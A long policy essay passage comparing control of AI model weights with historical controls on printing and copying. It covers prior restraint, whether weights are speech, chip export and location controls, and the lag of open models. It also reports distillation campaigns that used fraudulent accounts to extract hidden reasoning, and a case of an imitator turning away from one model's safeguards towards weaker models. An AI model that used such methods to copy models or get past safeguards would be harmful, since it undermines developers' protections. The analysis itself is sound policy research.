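Chinese officials faced a similar decision about their own companies. On 17 July, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Some observers, however, took Xi's support for open source as a firm commitment.

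Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so he looks for reasons why it hadn't. Open models had won Chinese companies attention, investors and skilled staff. They also suited companies short of chips, because users ran the models on their own computers. And cheap open models put pressure on American companies' prices.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the Chinese government to restrict open models. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, Chinese developers build some political censorship into the weights, and anyone who tries to reach a large audience online has to pass identity checks. He thinks a serious cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to bring restrictions. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in December 2026, is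 more hopeful about what activists can do with open models. Some models are small enough to run on a personal device, which makes them easier to hide than a duplicator. But a model can help a dissident write a leaflet without helping to distribute it, and distribution was always the more dangerous part of underground publishing.

China also has a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020 the government added several kinds of AI to it, including systems that recommend content to individual users. At the time, Trump's first administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. TikTok depends on such a system, so the change gave the Chinese government a say in any sale.

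Such a control could require a company to get permission before installing an advanced model on computers abroad. Its effect on open weights would depend on whether officials counted publication as an export. K3's weights are already public, so a licence requirement could no longer prevent their release, but the developer of a later model might have to apply for a licence before releasing it.

### Why American courts distrust licences to publish

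An American law that required a licence to publish weights would face an objection that Chinese officials do not have to consider, because US courts rarely allow a "prior restraint", a rule that stops publication in advance. The principle comes from England, where the jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769, long after the 1662 Act had lapsed, that a free press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications". The state could still punish authors afterwards.

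The main reason for the distinction is that licensing lets an official stop a work before a court has considered it. The official also has an incentive to refuse, because approving a harmful work will bring blame, while few people will know about a useful work that was rejected. An author who has to ask permission may avoid a subject altogether.

National security does not automatically override the principle. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a federal judge, at the government's request, temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. The 1979 ruling suggests that courts may accept a restraint on technical information if the danger is great enough, but the outcome shows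 that restraining one publisher achieves little once somebody else has the same material.

### Are weights speech?

All this matters only if publishing weights counts as speech. The judges who protected source code in Daniel Bernstein's case reasoned that programmers read it to understand one another's ideas. Nobody can read a file of several hundred billion weights that way. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, likewise expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not the weights.

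An essay in the online magazine Lawfare argues, by contrast, that a language model has a good claim to be "pure speech", because developers make it out of human expression and its purpose is to produce more. On that view, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the hardest test in First Amendment law, by showing that it has a compelling reason for a restriction and that nothing less restrictive would work.

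Critics of this argument ask whose speech the weights are. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at the company behind it might reject. If the answer does not express anybody's view, it is hard to see how the weights that produced it do. The essay does not claim that the First Amendment is irrelevant. A law that banned models for giving unwelcome political answers, for example, would target ideas, whatever the legal status of the weights.

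Courts could treat model weights as speech and still allow limits on them. When the film studios sued over DeCSS, the appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban because it was directed at what the program did. A law of that kind faces an easier test, in which the government needs a substantial interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A limit on weights that can help an amateur attack a power station might pass, but a limit on every model above a certain size would be harder to defend because it would include many models that nobody had found to be dangerous.

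Restrictions on Chinese models may also conflict with Americans' right to receive material from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Congress has also barred the president from using the main sanctions law to block "informational materials". If weights fall into that category, Bessent's threatened sanctions could not easily stop Americans from downloading K3, though they might still stop payments to Moonshot.

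No court has settled whether weights are speech, but Vagle wants any law that licenses them to include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described the basic protections for a licensing system in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove there that the law does not protect the film. The court must then rule promptly.

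The June order offered none of these protections. It came in a private letter with no published standard and no deadline for deciding on a licence, and it left a customer to go to court. The order restricted a service rather than a publication, so judges might not have required the *Freedman* protections. A law on releasing weights would be closer to film censorship, and prompt decisions could be the hardest requirement to meet. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but thorough tests of a new model may take weeks, and testers can still miss something that users find within days.

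## How far control of model weights could work

### Copying a model and running it

If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, the file takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A one-gigabit internet connection, which many homes now have, carries 125 million bytes a second, so it can transfer the file in about two and a quarter hours.

Running the model takes much more equipment. To answer at a useful speed, AI chips need the weights in their own fast memory, and one widely used chip has 80 gigabytes. The file would fill twelve and a half of these chips, so the user needs at least thirteen, plus spare memory for the text the model is processing. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a company with millions of customers would need many such groups.

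Some real models are larger. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. At one byte per weight, K3 would take a little over six hours to download and need at least 35 chips. Users can reduce both the download time and the number of chips by storing each weight less precisely, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat.

A samizdat typist spent days making a copy that anyone could then read for free. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy but are expensive to use. Officials have little chance of stopping people from copying weights that are already public, but they have a better chance of guarding the original file or limiting the supply of chips.

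### Guarding the original

Soviet enterprises protected secret documents by limiting who could see them and recording where each copy went. A developer can protect weights in much the same way. Customers receive a few kilobytes of text at a time, so a terabyte of weights leaving a data centre should be easy to notice. The developer can also slow the connections, as the unenforced American rule of 2025 would have required.

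A slow connection does not stop an employee from copying weights onto a drive, as Daniel Ellsberg copied the Pentagon Papers. It also does not help when a developer gives the weights to outsiders, as Meta did with LLaMA. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added security measures to protect the weights from attackers other than governments. Intelligence services are harder to stop, because they can bribe or threaten staff as well as break into computers.

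As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole a model would want to use it secretly. Such a theft would add only one holder of the weights, but if a thief published them, the effect would be the same as an open release.

Developers of closed models have good commercial reasons to guard their weights. The Stationers searched harder for pirated editions of their own books than for sedition, and a developer guarding its weights is likewise protecting its own property. This control also depends on only a few companies, which makes it easier to apply than any control on users.

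### Imitation without the file

A Swiss publisher could reprint a Paris book without the Paris printer's type by buying a copy and setting the text again. Distillation creates a similar problem for AI developers, because customers can train other models on any answers they sell.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

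Anthropic does not sell to companies in China, so, by its account, they used resellers who opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another group. Moonshot sent some of its customers' questions to Anthropic's model Claude, presented the answers to those customers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

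These are accusations by a competitor, but American security agencies have made similar ones. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank study, is more cautious. It credits Chinese developers with real engineering advances and accepts that test scores cannot show how much of their models' improvement came from those advances and how much from distillation.

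Better security for the weights would not stop imitators, because they never touch the weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, extracted hidden reasoning from its models without breaking any encryption or entering a database. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and imitators particularly want this text. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The difference measures what the full reasoning adds over summaries, not the value of distillation as a whole.

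Developers now concentrate on hiding that reasoning and banning the accounts that try to extract it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that paying users need to see the reasoning too, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

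A developer that blocks distillers also turns away paying customers, who can go elsewhere. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that defences at one company will push distillers towards less protected services. Anthropic had already seen Z.AI try to copy Fable's hacking skills, give up because of the model's safeguards, and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. English printers similarly moved their illegal work to the Netherlands after 1637.

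Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which it had not offered to the general public. Keeping a model off the market seems to be the surest defence against imitation, but few developers can afford to do that for long. Once a model is on sale, imitators can start distilling it almost immediately. During one campaign in early 2026, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

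### After the weights are public

Taking down a published file does not recall the copies people already have, as Meta learned from LLaMA and the film studios from DeCSS. Modified versions make recall even harder. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. If a court ordered the site to remove one Qwen file, somebody would still have to find all the models made from it.

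Takedowns could reduce casual use, because few people would store and share several terabytes of weights without a strong reason. DeCSS, by contrast, was short enough to print on a T-shirt. Companies that sell access to open models would probably obey an order to stop. Zhou describes a narrower measure, a Senate proposal to keep the US Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. That would influence what defence contractors build, but it would not affect a criminal who already had a copy.

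Vergennes's 1783 customs order hurt foreign publishers because they had to keep sending heavy crates of books down the same roads, whereas a model's weights have to cross a border only once.

Some researchers therefore want to make models safer before release. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove and better ways to strip dangerous abilities from open-weight models, and that it share both with China. Such a safeguard would resemble a copier's banknote detector, which blocks one harmful use without affecting other uses. But few people know how to alter a copier's detector, while anyone with the weights and enough chips can retrain a model.

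### Controls on chips

A few companies design the most capable AI chips, and fewer still can manufacture them. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than weights for the same reasons presses were easier to control than manuscripts. They are physical objects, take great skill to make, and need a building with plenty of electricity. But they can change hands after the first sale, as second-hand presses did under the 1662 Act.

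Smugglers have taken advantage of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to run some 400 copies of the trillion-weight model. Developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so smuggling on this scale weakens limits on using models more than limits on training them. The whole trade may be much larger, because prosecutors can count only the shipments they discover.

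Some American politicians want chips to report their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. A smuggler would not install it, so a useful system would have to be compulsory and hard to remove. Even then, if a chip stopped replying, officials would know only that something was wrong, much as the Romanian militia did not know who had a missing typewriter just because an office had reported it.

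Just Security argues that export controls can delay rivals but can no longer determine who leads in AI, since Chinese companies have kept releasing better models despite them. But nobody knows how good those models would have been if the companies could have bought all the chips they wanted.

Chip controls also become less effective as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 study reporting that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. When small models catch up, anyone with a good home computer can have abilities that previously required a data centre, although the newest models still need one.

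### Checking who rents the chips

Many people rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. Poland's licensed printers had to keep similar records of who ordered each job.

The distillation campaigns show how people get round identity checks. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity when an account looks suspicious, but a determined company can keep recruiting or inventing new customers.

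Cloud companies are more likely to notice a customer training a large model than one running a downloaded model. Training occupies thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so the customer cannot easily divide it among small accounts. Someone who rents thirteen chips to run a downloaded model looks like an ordinary business. The cloud company may know the customer's name without knowing what the model is doing, just as the Stationers knew the London printers who secretly took work from Michael Sparke.

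### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a test. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index that combines several tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then had scored 60.

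This method shows how long ago closed models were at the level of today's open ones, not how long open models will need to reach today's best. If closed models suddenly improve, the measured lag can stay short while the gap in ability grows. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would match them.

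AISI based the upper end of that estimate on simulated attacks. In one, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the stronger Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there does not mean a model could attack a well-protected company.

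Other estimates are similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, it found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 study. The gap seems to have narrowed for hacking skills, based on AISI's figures, and grown slightly for general ability, based on Epoch AI's, but the tests differ too much to show a clear trend.

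Scores may also understate the gap between open and closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable in everyday work than open models with similar scores. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest American closed models. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

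### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. Finding and fixing a weakness early does not protect people if they get the update late. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

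Suppose a defender removes half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. After a delay of d months, the share of weaknesses left is 2^(−d/h). A large software company with h = 3 would have about 40 per cent left after four months and 20 per cent after seven. A hospital with old equipment and h = 12 would have about 79 per cent left after four months and 67 per cent after seven. This is only an illustration, but it shows why the same delay could be very useful to one organisation and almost useless to another.

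Defenders also need access to the best closed models during those months. If the developer or the government gives access only to selected partners, other organisations have to wait for the partners' fixes. Some would rather use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one to defend itself, but cites a critic who thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders.

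A few months may not be enough to address dangers that are hard to fix. A programmer can correct faulty code in an afternoon, but developing a vaccine or setting up safety checks at all the companies that make DNA to order takes much longer. Anthropic says its research shows that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, developers cannot keep those abilities from being copied just by blocking questions about them.

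Closed developers also gain from a delay, because they have more time to sell something that nobody can get free. This commercial motive is a reason to scrutinize their estimates of how much safety a delay provides, but it does not make the estimates wrong.

### Must control fail?

The ease of copying gives opponents a powerful argument. Once one capable developer publishes its weights, secrecy at every other developer matters less. A limit therefore has to bind every company at that level in every country, or everyone can get whatever the least restrictive country allows. Chinese companies publish models a few months behind the best American ones, and within about a year smaller models that run on home computers can match them. On this view, American limits would mainly change whose open models people use, as France's limit on printers helped the Swiss.

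The evidence for each step is good, and together the steps make permanent prevention very unlikely. But the argument gives little indication of how long prevention could last. It also depends on somebody continuing to publish models near the frontier. Developers might stop if they ran short of money, or if the Chinese government decided that open models threatened its own security.

Supporters of control can point out that officials have never had so few producers to watch. England's 1662 Act allowed twenty master printers, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models or make the best chips. Those companies already want to keep their designs and weights secret. They also decide when to put a new model on sale, and imitators cannot begin before then. If each new ability reaches the public six months later than it otherwise would, defenders get six months to prepare for it.

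This argument is strong for the newest models but weak for anything followers can already build. It also depends on how much of Chinese developers' current lag results from controls. They may be behind because they lack chips, money or experience, and distillation may have kept them from falling further behind.

The new defences against distillation offer a rough test of how much the Chinese companies depend on it. If distillation is the core of their strategy, their models should fall further behind in 2027. If the lag stays about the same, their own engineering probably mattered more, unless they have found new ways to distil. A growing lag could be hard to interpret, because Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to start having trouble raising money in 2026, which would also slow them down.

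Based on the record so far, developers and governments can probably delay the spread of the most capable models by some months, but they have no reliable way to keep an ability from spreading once several developers have it.

### Writers who compare AI with printing

Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) argues from the history of printing that governments should regulate what AI does rather than the technology itself. Craftsmen could copy Gutenberg's press, and within fifty years every major European city had printers. Because open-source AI has spread in the same way, the essay recommends applying existing laws to fraud and discrimination and creating new agencies for unexpected harms.

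That advice suits models that are already public, since hacking a bank is a crime whichever model the hacker uses. History gives the advice only mixed support, though. The essay's example of a ruler who tried to control printing's effects is Pope Leo X, who in 1515 banned the publication of any book without the Church's approval. England later combined this kind of pre-publication licensing with a limit on presses that held back ordinary printing for decades. The comparison also overlooks how much harder a modern chip factory is to build than a press, which a sixteenth-century carpenter could make.

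Ali Ekber Cinar, a legal scholar at McGill University, draws a different lesson from English printing between the 1470s and the early 1700s. Cinar found that people needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules, according to Crisis Response Journal's *Lessons from the printing press in AI regulation*. Cinar wants a wide range of groups to help write AI rules, so that large companies cannot shape them alone.

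The Stationers fit this pattern well, and a closed developer could also profit from a rule that kept open competitors out. But a rule that benefits its supporters may still work. The Stationers were right that a few known printers would be easier to watch, even though they said so to protect their income.

### Where the comparison is weak

Historians know most about the evasions that left records. They can trace the Marprelate press because its helpers confessed, and the smugglers who supplied France because they wrote letters about their routes and prices. Printers who were never caught may have left no records, which makes the old controls look more effective than they were. People who were too frightened to copy a text also left few records, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

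The evidence on AI has the same problem. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so its figures leave out careful imitators who use methods it doesn't know about. Someone who successfully stole model weights would be even harder to detect.

Weights also differ from texts in how they cause harm. A censor feared a pamphlet because it might persuade thousands of readers, so he could count a ban as a success if only a few people saw the pamphlet. By that standard, the Soviet controls on samizdat did fairly well. But if a model can break into computers, one malicious user with enough chips may be able to do the harm alone. A control that limited the model to a hundred holders would still fail if one of them was a criminal gang.

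Other differences make control of weights more promising. A banned book stayed readable for centuries, but a stolen model is most useful in the first few months, before newer models surpass it and defenders learn to resist the attacks it makes possible. Delaying its spread does the most good during those months. Misuse may also be easier to detect than reading a banned book at home, because someone who uses a model to attack a company may leave traces that investigators can follow.

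Encryption software such as PGP may be a closer precedent than any text, because people run it, as they do model weights. Export controls delayed strong encryption but did not keep it from people who looked for it. But PGP ran on any home computer, whereas the largest models need dozens of expensive chips. The precedent will fit each model better as smaller models gain its abilities.

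## What controls on copying cost, and who paid

A control that delays copying can still do more harm than good. The harm is hard to measure because it includes books that scholars never wrote. Economists have estimated the effects of Catholic censorship and early printing presses on scholarship, the book trade and the growth of cities. None of these estimates measures the effect of limiting the number of presses, so they apply only indirectly to controls on machines.

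### Italian scholars and the Index

In 1559 Pope Paul IV ordered the first long Roman list of prohibited books, known as the Index. Catholics who read or kept a listed book risked excommunication and the loss of their property.

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure how much censorship damaged Italian scholarship. They identified nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted the editions of their works in modern library catalogues, and looked for their names in the Index. The median Italian scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 but only 27 in 1680–1749. The median for Europe as a whole fell only from 53 to 51.

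At first the censors acted mostly against leading authors. Later the gap between censored authors and the rest narrowed, which suggests able people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for church law.

Italy also had other problems, so the economists built a model to isolate the effect of censorship. It divides books into "compliant" ones that agreed with Church doctrine and "revolutionary" ones that did not. Each generation learns from the books it inherits, and printers choose whichever kind looks better. If r is the ratio of revolutionary to compliant printers and censors remove a share β of the revolutionary books, the next generation's ratio is (1 − β) × r². The ratio is squared because the more common kind of book gives new authors both more and better material to learn from.

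Without censorship, revolutionary books take over if they start with more than half the printers. With β at 18 per cent, the economists' estimate, they need to start with about 55 per cent. Their estimated share in 1470–1550 was 52 per cent, so even fairly mild censorship could reverse the trend. After three rounds of the formula, the share falls from 52 to 32 per cent with censorship and rises to 65 per cent without it. The full simulation ends at 29 per cent.

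Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher without censorship. The natural logarithm of 27 is 3.3, so for a scholar with 27 publications, raising the logarithm by 43 per cent gives about 110 publications. Half the effect came from the missing books and half from talented people choosing other work. By comparison, preventing the fall in Italian incomes would have raised the average logarithm by only 12 per cent.

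The result depends heavily on the starting share. If it had been 56 per cent instead of 52, the same rate of censorship would have slowed the spread of revolutionary books without reversing it. Counting editions is also a rough way to measure knowledge, since a popular preacher can have more editions than an original mathematician. The study is most useful for showing how censorship can do damage without punishing anyone, by leading people to avoid a subject in advance. A limit on presses doesn't necessarily have this effect, but it can if printers fear losing a valuable licence.

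### Where the forbidden authors went

Several cities and universities issued their own lists before the pope did. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) uses these lists to test whether censorship worked. It starts with a catalogue of almost 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, about 96,000 of them by authors whom Catholic authorities had listed. For each city and decade, it compares the change in printing of listed authors with the change for everyone else. This accounts for printers losing interest in most authors as their books get older.

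Before the University of Paris issued its list in 1544, an author later listed had a 2.3 per cent chance of being printed in any given decade in any given city within 500 kilometres. The list cut this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. Lists generally worked better under the government that issued them. Munich's list of 1582 reduced the chance by 1.2 points in its own territory and by a negligible 0.2 points outside it. Spain's list made little difference, probably because the Inquisition had already frightened printers away from such authors.

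Some of the printing moved elsewhere. Martin Luther's works, which presses in northern Italy had issued, increasingly came from Protestant towns further north and east. After most of the lists were issued, printers who had published forbidden authors became less likely to print anything, which suggests that some went out of business. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano compared Venetian printers who had specialised in forbidden books with those who had not and, according to Blasutto and de la Croix, also found that censorship affected how much was published.

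Cities that printed a larger share of forbidden books also attracted more prominent people and grew faster. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of authors, because a city's wealth and tolerance might have attracted both printers and thinkers. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) stated more firmly in a later summary that censorship "comes at the cost of losing creative minds".

A ban on named authors leaves a printer free to print other work. A limit on presses also affects people who want to print almanacs or price lists, so it burdens more people who have done nothing to worry the government.

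### What a local press was worth

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, identified 205 cities that had a printing press by 1500. These cities had grown no faster than others before printing arrived, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew 60 per cent faster than otherwise similar cities. Much of the benefit seems to have come from practical books, such as the hundreds of manuals printers sold that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. Ports gained most, and other cities gained little.

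Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. To account for this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed his press. The recipe for metal type was a trade secret that former apprentices carried outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier whatever their prospects. A simple comparison suggests that an early press made a city about 21 per cent larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, while the method based on distance gives 78 per cent. Distances from Paris, London, Venice and other cities did not produce a similar result, which supports the choice of Mainz. But the two estimates are far apart, and the higher one may mainly reflect cities that had the most to gain.

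Books were expensive to move. In the late sixteenth century, transporting them about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers raised their price by 20 per cent. England confined presses to four cities, so readers elsewhere paid more for books, and their towns had no printers' workshops where scholars, merchants and craftsmen could meet.

Still, the study compares having a press with having none, so it cannot show how much Paris lost by keeping thirty-six printing shops instead of fifty. *New media, competition and growth*, another study by the same economist, Dittmar, comes closer to that question. It follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities and looks at what happened when an owner died unexpectedly young. New firms entered the trade, and competition in the city increased for a long time afterwards. In Paris, the law made it much harder for new firms to enter this way, because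 a dead master's son or son-in-law had first claim on his place.

Printing without controls also did harm. Early printing cities in Germany and the Netherlands grew slowly during their religious wars. Dittmar connects these wars to printing, because print had helped to spread the Reformation. By making the wars more likely, printing may have undone some of its own economic benefits.

### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

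Writers often use the Ottoman Empire to show the harm of keeping out the printing press. The empire's first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic letters, opened in Istanbul in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's invention.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the delay protected the sultan's ability to collect taxes. Printing would have made his subjects richer and given him more wealth to tax. But he relied on religious scholars, who taught people face to face and told them that his rule was legitimate. If books weakened the scholars' influence, taxes would become harder to collect.

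In their model, the ruler's revenue is proportional to θ × e^(γθ), where θ measures how productively the ruler lets people use the new technology (1 means nobody uses it) and γ is the technology's effect on his legitimacy. If γ is −0.5, revenue is 0.61 with no printing, 0.74 when θ is 2 and 0.67 when θ is 3. The ruler therefore stops at 2, even though his subjects would be better off at 3. If γ is below −1, any use of the technology reduces revenue, so he bans it. Guns, by contrast, strengthened both the army and the sultan's hold on taxpayers, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly.

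The argument depends on evidence that sultans restricted printing. Many histories mention a 1485 edict banning it, but Coşgel and colleagues accept that nobody has established that this edict existed. To show that the technology was available, they point to the presses that Jews opened in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians opened in the 1560s, which printed in their own alphabets. They also cite the edict permitting the Turkish press. It promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, which they take to mean that the sultan was lifting an earlier restriction.

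Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the Ottoman ban on printing was a rumour that began in Europe. According to Blair (2023), a historian who taught Schwartz, modern writers mentioned four bans, but Schwartz could find decrees for only two, and neither was a ban. The 1588 decree protected European booksellers who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the 1727 decree allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open his press. Schwartz traced the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence when he published it in 1584. In the late seventeenth century Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any ban existed. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claimed bans of 1485 and 1515 unfounded.

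A later discovery complicates both accounts. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts printed from carved blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, which would mean it was using Arabic-script printing decades before it approved a press. But forgers may have made them, in which case they would not show what the law allowed.

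Schwartz's argument about the edicts is the stronger one. An official permission does not prove an earlier ban, because printers in many countries sought permissions to protect their business. Low demand could explain much of the delay. Coşgel and colleagues report literacy of only 2 or 3 per cent even around 1800, although a lack of cheap books would have helped keep it low. Informal pressure is also possible, but it would have left less evidence than an edict.

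Printing so late may still have seriously harmed the empire. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the delay to slower growth in education in the parts of Europe that the Ottomans ruled. But any such harm came from having few presses, whatever the reason there were so few. Without better evidence of a ban, nobody can attribute it to a control.

### Copying in Soviet laboratories and offices

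The Soviet Union restricted copiers, but the effect on its science is hard to measure. After officials had the physicist Vladimir Fridkin's copier destroyed, his colleagues had to borrow foreign journals, order photographs or take notes by hand.

The government tried to make up for some of this. An institute founded in Moscow in 1952 published summaries of scientific articles from around the world, and the state reprinted whole foreign journals, mostly without permission until it joined an international copyright convention in 1973. A chemist could learn from a summary that a useful article existed, but still had to get hold of it. Central reprinting worked better for famous journals than for an obscure paper that only a few people needed.

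Soviet researchers also had trouble travelling, writing to foreigners and buying equipment, so a slow project might have had several causes. Mathematics and theoretical physics need less equipment and less data than most fields, so the great Soviet achievements in them do not show that scarce copying was harmless. Fridkin's story shows at most that scientists wanted a copier badly enough to visit a colleague's room to use one.

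Complying with the rules could take an office little time. If each sample took ten minutes to type, a Romanian office with fifty typewriters spent about one working day a year on samples. Permissions, such as the signature required for every photocopy at *Moscow News*, probably wasted more time. People will get a signature to copy an important document, but they may not bother for a minor one.

### Who paid for the older controls

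Book buyers paid for the monopolies that governments gave printers. Part of the difference between a Paris publisher's price and a Swiss pirate's covered legitimate expenses, such as paying authors. The rest moved money from readers to the publisher, which was unfair to readers but not a loss to the country as a whole. The country lost when someone who would have bought a book at the pirate's price didn't buy it at the publisher's.

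Searches and record-keeping rules affected people with no interest in politics, from English landlords to Romanian clerks and Soviet bakery staff. These rules took up time and gave local officials a reason to look into other people's affairs.

Self-censorship probably did the most damage for the least effort by officials. It first harmed writers and editors who guessed too cautiously at what was banned, and then readers, who could not know what they were missing.

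Corrupt licensers and customs officers made money from the rules by taking bribes. A bribe, like a monopoly price, moves money from one person to another, but it also lets rich smugglers evade rules that still bind poor ones.

The controls also hurt governments, because people stopped taking their rules seriously. English and French officials often overlooked missing licences. This made bad rules bearable, but it also taught respectable printers that they could ignore the law when it suited everyone.

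### Losing access to a model

Limits on AI weights could impose similar burdens, though there is much less evidence. The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two closed models to comply with an American export order. Selected institutions got Mythos back while Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone, so large, well-connected organisations regained access before ordinary customers did. There are few public figures on how much work customers lost.

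The shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington could not turn off. Moonshot released Kimi K3 sixteen days after the order ended, but it must have trained the model earlier, so the release was not a response to the order. Chinese models made up a large share of downloads on Hugging Face, but low prices are an obvious alternative explanation for their popularity. The move to Chinese models began before the order, though the order may have sped it up.

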